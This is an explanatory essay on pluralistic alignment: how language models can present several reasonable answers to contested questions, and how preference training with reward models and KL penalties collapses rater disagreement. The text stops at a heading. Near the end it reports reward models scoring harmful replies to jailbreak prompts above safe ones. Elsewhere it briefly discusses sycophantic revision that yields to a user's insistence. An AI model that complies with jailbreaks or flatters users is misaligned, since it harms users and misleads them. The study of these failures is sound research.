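# Pluralistic alignment: whether AI models can keep several coherent answers to contested questions

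## Contested questions and three ways a model can keep several answers

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. People differ in both, so researchers in pluralistic alignment, a branch of this field, want systems that can represent a range of values and perspectives instead of one averaged set. Most of their work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024).

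A resident might ask a chatbot whether her city should expand its car-free streets, a question on which her equally well-informed neighbors disagree. If the model gives every resident the same single answer, it hides the disagreement. It could instead preserve the disagreement in some form by presenting all the defensible answers at once, by arguing from whatever priorities the resident names, or by giving different residents different answers in the proportions a survey of the city would show. A model that can do one of these three things may be very bad at the others.

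### From a distribution to a reply

Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on how developers train chatbots, describes how a language model writes a reply. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a chunk of a word or words) given the tokens before it, selects one, and repeats the process. The selection usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different replies. A question therefore determines a probability distribution over whole responses, and the reply a user reads is one sample from it. Developers can adjust the amount of chance through a setting called temperature. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study of chatbots' errors about the law, explains that at temperature zero the model in theory always returns its most likely response. At higher temperatures, the possible responses become more equally likely.

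A single reply is poor evidence of how a model's answers are distributed. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) recommends running the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, then grouping the replies that mean the same thing and counting them. If 70 out of 100 replies favor more car-free streets, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.7. The estimate depends on how the replies are grouped, which is a matter of judgment. For example, "Expand, but let taxis through" could count as support for more car-free streets or as a separate position.

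A model's reply may not reflect a settled opinion. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot never commits to one. At each point, a set of objects fits the answers so far, and every new answer rules some of them out. At the end, the model produces one of those that remain, and another run from the same point may produce a different one. Models may well produce verdicts about car-free streets in the same way.

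Developers first train a base model, which continues text, on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. Further training turns it into a chatbot. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot of the same size with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

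Some of that change comes from imitating sample questions and answers. The stage that matters most for contested questions is training on preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, higher for the sort of response that raters pick. The chatbot then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert notes that AI models now do much of the rating.

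A reward model only approximates what people want, and training a chatbot too hard to raise the score it gives makes the chatbot worse. The regularization chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. Most developers who use RLHF therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from the one it had before RLHF. The heavier the penalty, the closer the chatbot stays to its starting point and the less the reward model influences it.

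Preference training is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book describes it alongside imitation and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. No program can check an answer about car-free streets, so raters' preferences presumably matter most there. Two raters who disagree about cars will pick opposite replies, but the reward model must still give each reply a single score. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that this kind of training narrows the range of answers a model gives.

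### What makes a question contested

Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for instance for safety. A contested question has more than one reasonable answer, because the evidence is inconclusive or because people's values differ. The year the city closed its first street to cars is a factual matter, even if few residents know it.

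Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer has an evidence clause and a population clause joined by "or", and that "or" is somewhat suspect. Philosophers of education have long argued over a similar problem, when a teacher should present a matter as controversial. Going by whether anyone disagrees gives bad results, because some people deny that the Holocaust happened and their denial does not make it an open question. Michael Hand proposes the epistemic criterion, which he first defended in 2008 and returned to in *Revisited* (2026). Under this criterion, a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. The evidence clause is close to Hand's criterion, but the population clause still depends on how many people hold a view, though with a higher threshold. Large populations have believed things that anyone could check and find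 false, and the definition, read literally, counts those beliefs as reasonable. The obvious fix is to let popular support count only where the dispute is about values and no evidence could settle it.

People can have value disputes of that sort without anyone being stupid or selfish. Two residents can accept the same traffic counts and air measurements and still disagree about how to weigh clean air against a disabled neighbor's trip to the pharmacy. Most philosophers who write about public reason, the idea that political rules must be justifiable to the people who live under them, assume that deep disagreement arises from the normal working of human reason under reasonably good conditions. John Rawls gave the most influential account of why, which he called the "burdens of judgment", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* records extensive criticism of it.

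Some questions are underspecified, meaning they have several good answers only because the asker left something out. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example "Recommend me a good book", where the right reply depends on the reader's age, interests and language. Another is "Which continent is the most diverse?", which has different answers for different senses of "diverse". A rough test is to supply the missing detail and see whether the disagreement goes away. Naming the city, the streets and the hours of closure will shrink the dispute about cars a little, since some people were picturing different plans, but it will not end the dispute.

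### Three kinds of pluralism

**Overton pluralism** takes its name from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output includes every answer in the window and none from outside it, which a single response can do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that chatbots already do a little of this, since their long replies typically mention a few perspectives. Deciding which answers belong in the window is hard because, as *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) emphasizes, an answer may be reasonable to some people and not to others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, clustering the replies, and polling again on which clusters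 are reasonable, with a minimum level of support for inclusion. They concede that a badly drawn window leads to false balance.

**Steerable pluralism** means that a model can answer from a viewpoint someone specifies. Given a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, the model should produce a response that is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Changing the response is not enough, since a model can react to a demographic label by producing a stereotype of the group, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. Some attributes also narrow the possible answers more than others. An ethical theory may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, whereas the members of a named population may still disagree.

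Under **distributional pluralism**, a model sampled many times should give each answer as often as some reference population does. This is useful to a researcher piloting a survey with a model, but the researcher must first specify the population. Even then, a model can match the population's overall split while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences gets both badly wrong, yet its overall split is 50–50, the same as the population's.

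### One question, three tests

Wu and Bodhwani apply all three uses to the car-free streets question. With hypothetical numbers, they suppose that 50% of residents would expand car-free streets broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions, and 20% would keep current access. The Overton test is whether a response covers all three positions. In the steerable test, a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the response must follow that priority and explain it. The distributional test compares the model's answers over many runs with the 50/30/20 split. One can easily construct a model that passes any one of these tests and fails the other two.

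A hypothetical model answers every question about the streets with the same careful survey of all three positions. It passes the Overton test but fails the steerable test, because it gives the same survey even when asked to put limited mobility first. When it has to choose a single option, it always picks exemptions, which 30% of residents favor.

Another model gives one short verdict per reply, and over a thousand runs its verdicts split almost exactly 50/30/20. Each resident sees only one position, so the model fails the Overton test regardless of the totals. If adding the mobility condition leaves those proportions unchanged, the model still recommends broad expansion in half of its replies, whether or not that serves people who cannot walk far, so it also fails the steerable test.

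Suppose a model handles the mobility condition very well, arguing for exemptions and working out where drop-off points should go. With no condition in the prompt, it recommends broad expansion every time and mentions no alternatives. The model is steerable, but most users will never find out because they will ask the question without a condition.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be unable to satisfy all of these goals, and that Overton pluralism in particular may conflict with distributional pluralism. A position that 2% of residents hold belongs in every Overton response if it is reasonable, but should appear in only one distributional sample in fifty. An Overton response is also a balanced overview, which hardly anyone gives when answering a survey. Research has been uneven across the goals. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a goal and a human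 reference group, and sorted them by goal and group. Some papers counted more than once, which gave 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton.

### What coherence adds

A model could pass the Overton test by replying that some residents want more car-free streets for cleaner air, some want exemptions out of fairness, and others value the freedom to drive. This reply includes every position but gives the resident who asked almost nothing to think with, because it reduces each position to a slogan.

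A viewpoint worth keeping has reasons for its verdict and implications for related questions, so it stays coherent under follow-up questions. Someone who wants exemptions because certain residents cannot walk far would exempt delivery vans only if they carry what those residents need, and would give electric cars no special treatment, since exhaust was never the reason for the exemption. If a model presenting that view exempts all electric cars because they are clean, it has switched to a different view without saying so. As in the game of 20 questions, each answer limits which later answers will fit. Matching survey shares doesn't ensure this coherence, since a model could reproduce the 50/30/20 split by printing single letters with no reasons behind them.

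*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* makes a related criticism, that Overton pluralism reduces plurality to a list. In a hospital, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate differ over which concerns are relevant and which justifications are valid. A list with one sentence from each would leave out most of their disagreement.

A viewpoint can change during a conversation and still be coherent. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a pluralistic model should mark any view it expresses as partial and point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence. Revision is fine when it "tracks reasons rather than power". The case for expansion should change if the resident produces good evidence that shops on closed streets lost trade, but not if she only repeats herself more firmly. Testing whether a model does this takes several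 related questions, because a single reply won't show it.

### Epistemic diversity and group diversity

Researchers who count viewpoints may be measuring group diversity or epistemic diversity. Group diversity is about whose views a model's output represents. Epistemic diversity, as Kirsten and colleagues use the term, is the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available. A reply about car-free streets might quote a shopkeeper, a cyclist and a wheelchair user, which makes it diverse by group, but its reasons are narrow if all three argue from air quality. Three traffic engineers of the same age and background might disagree about whether closures reduce traffic or just move it to the next street. A reply that set out their arguments would have little group diversity but more epistemic diversity.

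Kirsten and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If three groups each know several things, a system that presents one from each represents the groups equally but omits most of what they know. The two kinds of diversity overlap where group membership shapes what people know, as with the wheelchair user, who has probably noticed things about curbs that the engineers have not.

Epistemic diversity also applies to questions that are not contested. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, all of them valid, so the proofs do not compete. Kirsten and colleagues tested ten models, including Qwen 2.5, and found that the models often gave only Euclid's classical proof, even over repeated attempts. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list over 100 samples, and they named Einstein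 most often.

Results like these don't show whether the model lacks the other answers or can produce them but rarely does. Kirsten and colleagues therefore distinguish accessible diversity, which ordinary prompting brings out, from latent diversity, which they estimate by repeatedly asking for a new answer and excluding those already given. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was about a hundredth of latent diversity. A gap this large indicates that the model can produce other answers but that users will rarely see them with ordinary prompts. When latent diversity is also low, the model may lack the knowledge, or the repeated prompting may have failed to bring it out.

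## Arguments for keeping several answers, and the objections

Even if models can produce valid answers that users rarely see, showing users those answers still needs a justification. Writers on pluralistic alignment give political reasons, epistemic reasons and reasons based on scale. They often mix these together, although each kind rests on different premises and has different weaknesses.

### The political argument

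1. On some questions of value, people who reason well and share the same evidence still disagree.
2. Anyone who settles such a question for other people owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and on these questions nobody has one.
3. A model that everyone uses, and that gives everyone the same answer, settles the question for them.
4. So the model should keep the reasonable answers open.

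The usual authority for the first premise is the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic human values are many and cannot be reduced to one, that they often conflict, and that some share no common scale. On this view, both sides in the dispute over clean air and access give up something valuable, and no calculation would show that either is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many ambiguities in Berlin's account. The account also leaves open who should choose when values conflict, so a mayor could accept all of it and still conclude that she may as well decide, since somebody has to.

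Rawls's work on public reason supplies the missing step, but only for governments, which owe citizens a justification because they coerce them. A chatbot doesn't coerce the resident, who can ignore its advice about cars or ask a friend. Few people think a newspaper columnist wrongs her readers by telling them the city should close more streets. "Settles" is too strong a word for a model's effect on one user. The argument works only if the model's influence is large, hard to notice or the same for everybody, so it depends heavily on the argument from scale.

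### The epistemic argument

1. Every inquirer has blind spots that come from her own training and experience, and she can rarely find them alone.
2. People who start from different assumptions can find them for her.
3. A group that agrees too early may adopt the worse theory and stop collecting the evidence that would correct it.
4. So a model that people use for inquiry should keep rival answers in view while the evidence is still coming in.

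This argument applies even when a question has a single right answer. Its first half comes largely from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who held that communities produce knowledge and that its quality depends on how they organize themselves. Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply her view to the raters who train chatbots. They use the example of primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy stressed the role of males and missed the active role of females until more women entered the field.

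Peptic ulcer research is the standard example for the worry that scientists may agree too early. Researchers had two main hypotheses about the cause, excess acid and bacteria. They dropped the bacterial hypothesis in the mid-twentieth century and worked on acid for decades, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial hypothesis in the 1980s and eventually won a Nobel Prize. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a formal model of such cases. In his model, a community keeps pursuing both theories if its members see only some of each other's results, or if they start out with extreme beliefs. If both conditions hold, the members never converge on the truth. Zollman concluded that science needs *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

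Other philosophers who have examined such models warn that limiting communication is poor advice for real scientists. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that sustain diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. The epistemic argument therefore supports keeping rival answers only until there is enough evidence to choose between them.

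Another objection is that scientists run trials and criticize each other's results, whereas a chatbot that lists two theories of ulcers has tested neither. Barman and colleagues consider a related objection, that language models reproduce statistical patterns and do not track truth. They reply that RLHF is meant to make a model's responses resemble those of knowledgeable people, so standards for good inquiry can guide its design. This reply seems right for the raters, who have experience of their own, but it doesn't explain what a user gains from reading several answers.

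Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) offer a better explanation in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. Disagreement is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning or information is. A doctor who learns that well-informed colleagues reject her diagnosis has a reason to be less confident, even before she hears their arguments. A user who gets one fluent answer to a disputed question gets no such warning. On this version of the argument, the model only has to tell the user that informed people disagree and, ideally, why.

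### When developers may discard disagreement

Fazelpour and Fleisher call it perspectival homogenization when some part of a system's design, evaluation or alignment unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. A majority vote among raters removes the minority's judgment entirely, and a weighted average dilutes it. Developers can also lose that judgment earlier, when they choose whom to ask. In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the model's output. Her colleagues miss it, and the developers, who see only the votes, take her for an outlier.

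Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think every minority view should be kept, so developers need a way to tell which disagreements are relevant. They expect disagreement to be most valuable in tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on knowledge that people acquire in particular circumstances, and to add little in routine work. Contrary to a common assumption, they argue that disagreement matters beyond subjective tasks, because experts who label clinical data, for instance, also disagree in informative ways. They advise developers to collect raters' reasons along with their verdicts. Developers can then give less weight to a rater who relies on a fallacy and more to a conclusion that several raters reach through independent reasoning.

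Adding raters from a marginalized group may not be enough to capture that group's standpoint. In the feminist epistemology that Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on, people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically, with others, about the oppression a group faces. Someone can belong to the group without having done so.

Some disagreement among raters is just inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two human feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), however, warns that developers who discard disagreement as error lose real differences in values. The two positions are compatible if developers filter out raters who contradict themselves but keep consistent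 raters who disagree with the majority.

### The argument from scale

1. Very many people put similar questions to a few models.
2. On a contested question, each of these models tends to give everyone much the same answer.
3. People who rely on the same answer overlook the same alternatives, and the text they publish becomes training data for later models.
4. So a habit that would be harmless in one adviser can narrow what a whole society considers.

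The comparison with a columnist fails here because her readers can usually find another columnist who disagrees with her. Barman and colleagues expect many specialized models to appear, but they also expect market forces to keep much of the world's population using a few general ones every day. Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often useful to the person who asked, but part of their concern is that its repeated use by many people concentrates attention on a small set of examples and methods.

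The third premise is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested the part about training data. Earlier researchers had shown that a single model gets worse when trained repeatedly on its own text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, December 2025) reports an experiment on whether a group of different models that learn from their own output would deteriorate less. Knowledge collapse is the feared reduction of human knowledge to the most dominant and central ideas.

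Hodel and West used two small, old models, OPT-125m and GPT-2, and about 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They divided the text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its own share. Each copy then wrote continuations of passages from its share. They pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally again, and used them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on real Wikipedia text the models had not trained on. Their diversity score is exp(−Σ *w* ln *w*), where *w* is each model's weight in the group. It equals the number of models when all the weights are equal.

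A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the real text rather than a share of it, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity for both types of model. In a later version of the paper, Hodel and West repeated the test with larger models of about 350 million parameters, and the best number of models rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round made little difference to the best number.

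Hodel and West accept that the size of each share partly explains the result. Splitting the text gives each model less of it, and once the text has become bad, less of it does less harm. They propose that the rest of the explanation is that text helps a model only if it is closer to the truth than the model already is. This is seldom true of a model's own output, but it may be true of another model's. Further trials support them. When they gave each additional model new text instead of a slice of the old, diverse groups did better throughout, whereas adding more similar models did not prevent the decline.

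The experiment supports diversity among models. The only variation it tested within a model was temperature, which had little effect on the best number of models. A temperature of 0.5 barely changed perplexity, 1.0 slightly improved the single model, and 2.0 made the diverse groups much worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether one model that deliberately kept several coherent viewpoints would resist collapse. It also measured perplexity on Wikipedia, which is very different from opinions about contested questions such as car-free streets.

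Someone could even use the experiment to argue against pluralism within a model and for many opinionated models that disagree with each other. Fazelpour and Fleisher's distinctions allow for this. Several content moderation systems might each ignore their own minority of raters and still make very different mistakes, if their raters came from different populations. Society would then have variety even though each system was homogenized. But anyone who used only one system would still see only one view, and if Barman and colleagues are right about the market, most people will use one of very few.

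### False balance

Critics of pluralism worry that models trained to present several views will often give too much space to poorly supported ones. For example, if a resident asked whether traffic exhaust harms children's lungs, a model that spent half its reply on the doubters' views would mislead her.

Fazelpour and Fleisher, following earlier work by Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, reply that how a model should present competing views depends on the evidence for them. Where the views are equally justified, the model should balance them. Developers can measure this balance with entropy, which is highest when every view gets the same space. Where there is a justified consensus, the model should show views in proportion to their support, because equal space would make outlying views look better supported than they are. If 97% of the relevant experts agree, the model should give the view of the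 other 3% a sentence at most.

The reply is sound, but it assumes that someone can tell a justified consensus from an ordinary one. Political neutrality, which has its own tests, has the same problem. In the 1960s most ulcer specialists would have wrongly blamed acid. Presenting views in proportion to their support at least limits the damage in such cases. It would have given the bacterial hypothesis a brief mention, whereas a single answer would have left it out.

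### Who draws the window

Critics can fairly ask who gave developers the authority to decide which views are reasonable.

Developers already exercise this power, though. Barman and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. Of those who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, almost 90% had a university degree, and none was 65 or older. The contractors' instructions classed a sentence defending Stalin's precautions against his enemies as potentially harmful. That may be sensible, but it is a decision about the window. A developer who trains a model to give one answer has chosen the narrowest possible window, so the objection counts at least as much against single answers.

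Barman and colleagues propose that a panel with varied backgrounds and values write the raters' instructions, within limits set by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They concede that people dispute how to interpret the declaration, but they know of no starting point that is less controversial. They also suggest asking some raters to judge openly as liberals and others as conservatives, so that the mix of raters provides balance and nobody has to feign neutrality. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) say disagreement counts when it comes from groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability a decision materially affects.

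These proposals would exclude some views, such as openly racist ones, and would make the process of drawing the window more public. They wouldn't narrow the dispute about cars much, since closing streets affects nearly everyone in the city and no major position on it violates human rights. The declaration doesn't help with factual disputes.

### Decisions and direct replies

One objection is that some decisions require a single answer. A court has to issue one binding ruling, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* observes, and a city council has to open a street to cars or close it. But in many countries, judges who disagree with a ruling publish dissents, and later courts sometimes adopt their reasoning. The council needs a single answer only at the end of its debate, so a model should still be free to give councillors several beforehand, when hearing about another option can still change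 the vote. The objection is stronger when the model itself acts, for example by booking a taxi, because it can't carry out several options at once, though it can still ask which one the user prefers.

Many users want a direct reply. A resident with half a minute before a meeting may find an even-handed survey of car policy useless, and insisting that she needs one would be condescending. Bao and colleagues point out that common evaluations exaggerate the case for directness, because graders who look at one reply at a time may score a model as less helpful when it leaves a disagreement open or asks for missing information. In their pilot, which used 91 artificial prompts and four contemporary models, only 13.7% of 364 responses fully handled the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity in the prompt. This low rate doesn't show that users want more such responses.

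For most questions, the model can compromise by giving a short verdict and adding a sentence that names the main alternative and what the choice depends on. It can leave the details to later turns. If the user states her priorities, a steerably pluralistic model answers her directly anyway. A user who asks for a restaurant probably doesn't need the added sentence.

### Tasks where variation is a fault

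Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts the reasons for wanting or avoiding variation in a model's answers by the purpose of the task. Variation is mostly a fault when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, since it means errors or unreliable safeguards, but uniformity is the fault when the purpose is creativity or fair representation of different people. One question can involve several purposes. For example, a model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should be uniform about drug interactions and dangerous doses while offering a range of treatments.

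*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks more finely, by what a user would count as a meaningful difference between two replies.

| Type of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
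| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable, low-energy room | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | The creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

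Jain and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring these differences. They collected five replies to each of 344 prompts from five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the prompt specified the kind of difference that suited the task, those three models kept to one answer. On mathematics problems, the same approach produced two or three distinct methods, while general requests for diversity did not. However, the models first had to recognize the type of task, which commercial models did about 85% of the time and open-weight models about half the time.

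Dhingra treats divergent chains of reasoning as a risk because some of them lead to wrong answers, while Jain and colleagues want several methods that reach the same answer. The risk is real when nobody checks the steps, but it is no reason to withhold a second valid proof from a student. Dhingra's category of factual tasks also assumes that a correct answer is available, when experts are sometimes still looking for it. A model that always gives the same answer to such questions is consistent but misleading.

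Consistency has its own value in business and regulated work. Dhingra notes that companies treat it as a compliance failure when a chatbot answers the same question in different ways, and that some laws require high-stakes systems to keep auditable records. This is a serious objection to distributional pluralism, under which two residents who ask the same question may get opposite verdicts by chance. It is a weak objection to Overton pluralism, because a city's official chatbot could satisfy an auditor by giving every resident an identical overview of all three positions on car-free streets.

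## How training on pooled preferences reduces several answers to one

Training on raters' preferences tends to concentrate a model's responses on one answer, or a few, when more are reasonable. Researchers call this collapse. Much of it results from the mathematics of the training method and would happen even if every rater were careful and the reward model fitted their choices perfectly.

### From comparisons to a score

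Suppose raters compare two replies about car-free streets. Reply A argues for expanding them, reply B argues for keeping current access, and 60% of the raters pick A. Developers usually fit the reward model's scores, written *r*, with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(a rater picks A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Dividing this by the probability of picking B gives the odds of A over B, which are exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so the gap between the two scores must be ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the odds, because they depend only on the gap.

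The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one scale of quality. A score gap of 0.405 fits a hundred wavering people who would each pick A six times in ten, and it fits 60 firm supporters and 40 firm opponents equally well. At this stage the scores still contain the 60/40 split, but nobody could tell from them whether there were two camps.

### From a score to a policy

The split itself disappears in the next step, when training changes the chatbot's policy, its probability distribution over responses. Call the policy before preference training π_ref, the reference policy, and the new one π. Training looks for the π that maximizes

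average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the responses *y* that the new policy produces, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the chatbot's best policy is to always give the highest-scoring reply, because any lower-scoring reply would reduce its average score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with raters who split 51 to 49. The model ends up giving the answer that 51% prefer every time.

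With the penalty, a reply becomes more expensive as it becomes more common. At the optimum, *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) must be the same for every reply, because otherwise training could improve the total by shifting some probability from a reply where this quantity is low to one where it is high. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant cancels when we compare two replies, so the new odds of A over B are the old odds times exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β). For the 60/40 raters that factor is 1.5 to the power 1/β. From an even start, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5, and the chatbot argues for expansion 60% of the time, just as the raters would. With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and it argues for expansion about 98% of the time.

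*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general version of this result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A if it was equally likely to give either answer before training.

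| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically always |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically always |

These figures describe the optimum. In practice, training usually stops short of it and reward models make mistakes, so the figures indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

Setting β to 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before this training. If it previously gave reply B nine times in ten, β = 1 leaves A at 14%, although 60% of raters prefer it. A heavy penalty also preserves more of the reference model's faults, such as rambling and false statements. Developers want training to suppress these strongly, but the same β controls how strongly it suppresses minority opinions.

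Some sharpening is also useful when raters disagree only by mistake. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters disagree with each other 37% of the time. Much of this disagreement seems to be random error, which overweighting the majority helps filter out. But the formula treats such errors the same way as a real dispute about cars.

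### Pooled raters and the Borda count

With two replies, the majority's choice gets the higher score, but with three or more, the outcome depends on a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied raters who differ in ways the reward model can't see, such as their identity, their income, or the instructions they were following. They call these unseen differences hidden context. They proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one in the set.

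If a response beats its rivals more often, on average, than the scores predict, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

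The Borda count is used in elections in a more familiar form. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. We can add a third reply about cars, C, which sets out both positions fairly, and consider two pools of 100 raters.

| Rankings, best to worst | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters: A, C, B; 40 raters: B, C, A | 120 | 80 | 100 |
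| 45 raters: A, C, B; 35 raters: B, C, A; 20 raters: C, A, B | 110 | 70 | 120 |

The balanced reply loses to A in the two-camp pool but wins in the three-camp pool, because everyone except the 20 raters who put it first puts it second. If a chatbot starts with equal probabilities for each reply and is trained with β = 0.1 on Bradley-Terry scores fitted to each pool, it gives the balanced reply about 6% of the time in the two-camp case and about 80% in the three-camp case.

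Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily work against balanced replies. If both sides rank the balanced reply C second, and C's own supporters rank A second, C beats A whenever fewer than half of the raters rank A first. A balanced reply has a fairly good chance of winning on a contested question with no majority view. The chatbot then gives only an overview, which helps Overton pluralism but harms distributional pluralism.

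This depends on partisans accepting the overview as their second choice. Some may rank it last because they dislike answers that don't take a side. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers, and this preference could work against Overton pluralism.

The result also depends on which replies the raters see. Suppose the two-camp pool also judges two weaker rewordings of B, and everyone ranks them directly below B. A first place is now worth four points, and the scores are 280 for B, 240 for A and 220 for C. The minority's reply wins, even though no one has changed their mind about cars. Language models usually write the replies that raters compare, so a position can gain an advantage unrelated to its support if a model tends to write many variants of it.

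Borda counts also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose raters come mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The information is a slight inconvenience to them and matters enormously to the low-income minority, but each comparison counts the same, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They acknowledge that counting intensity is risky too, because it gives extra weight to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

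They found a real case of hidden context in HH-RLHF, where some raters picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on the two halves combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the one trained on both. The combined model's scores followed neither group's standard, though each standard was reasonably clear.

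### When raters have no favorite

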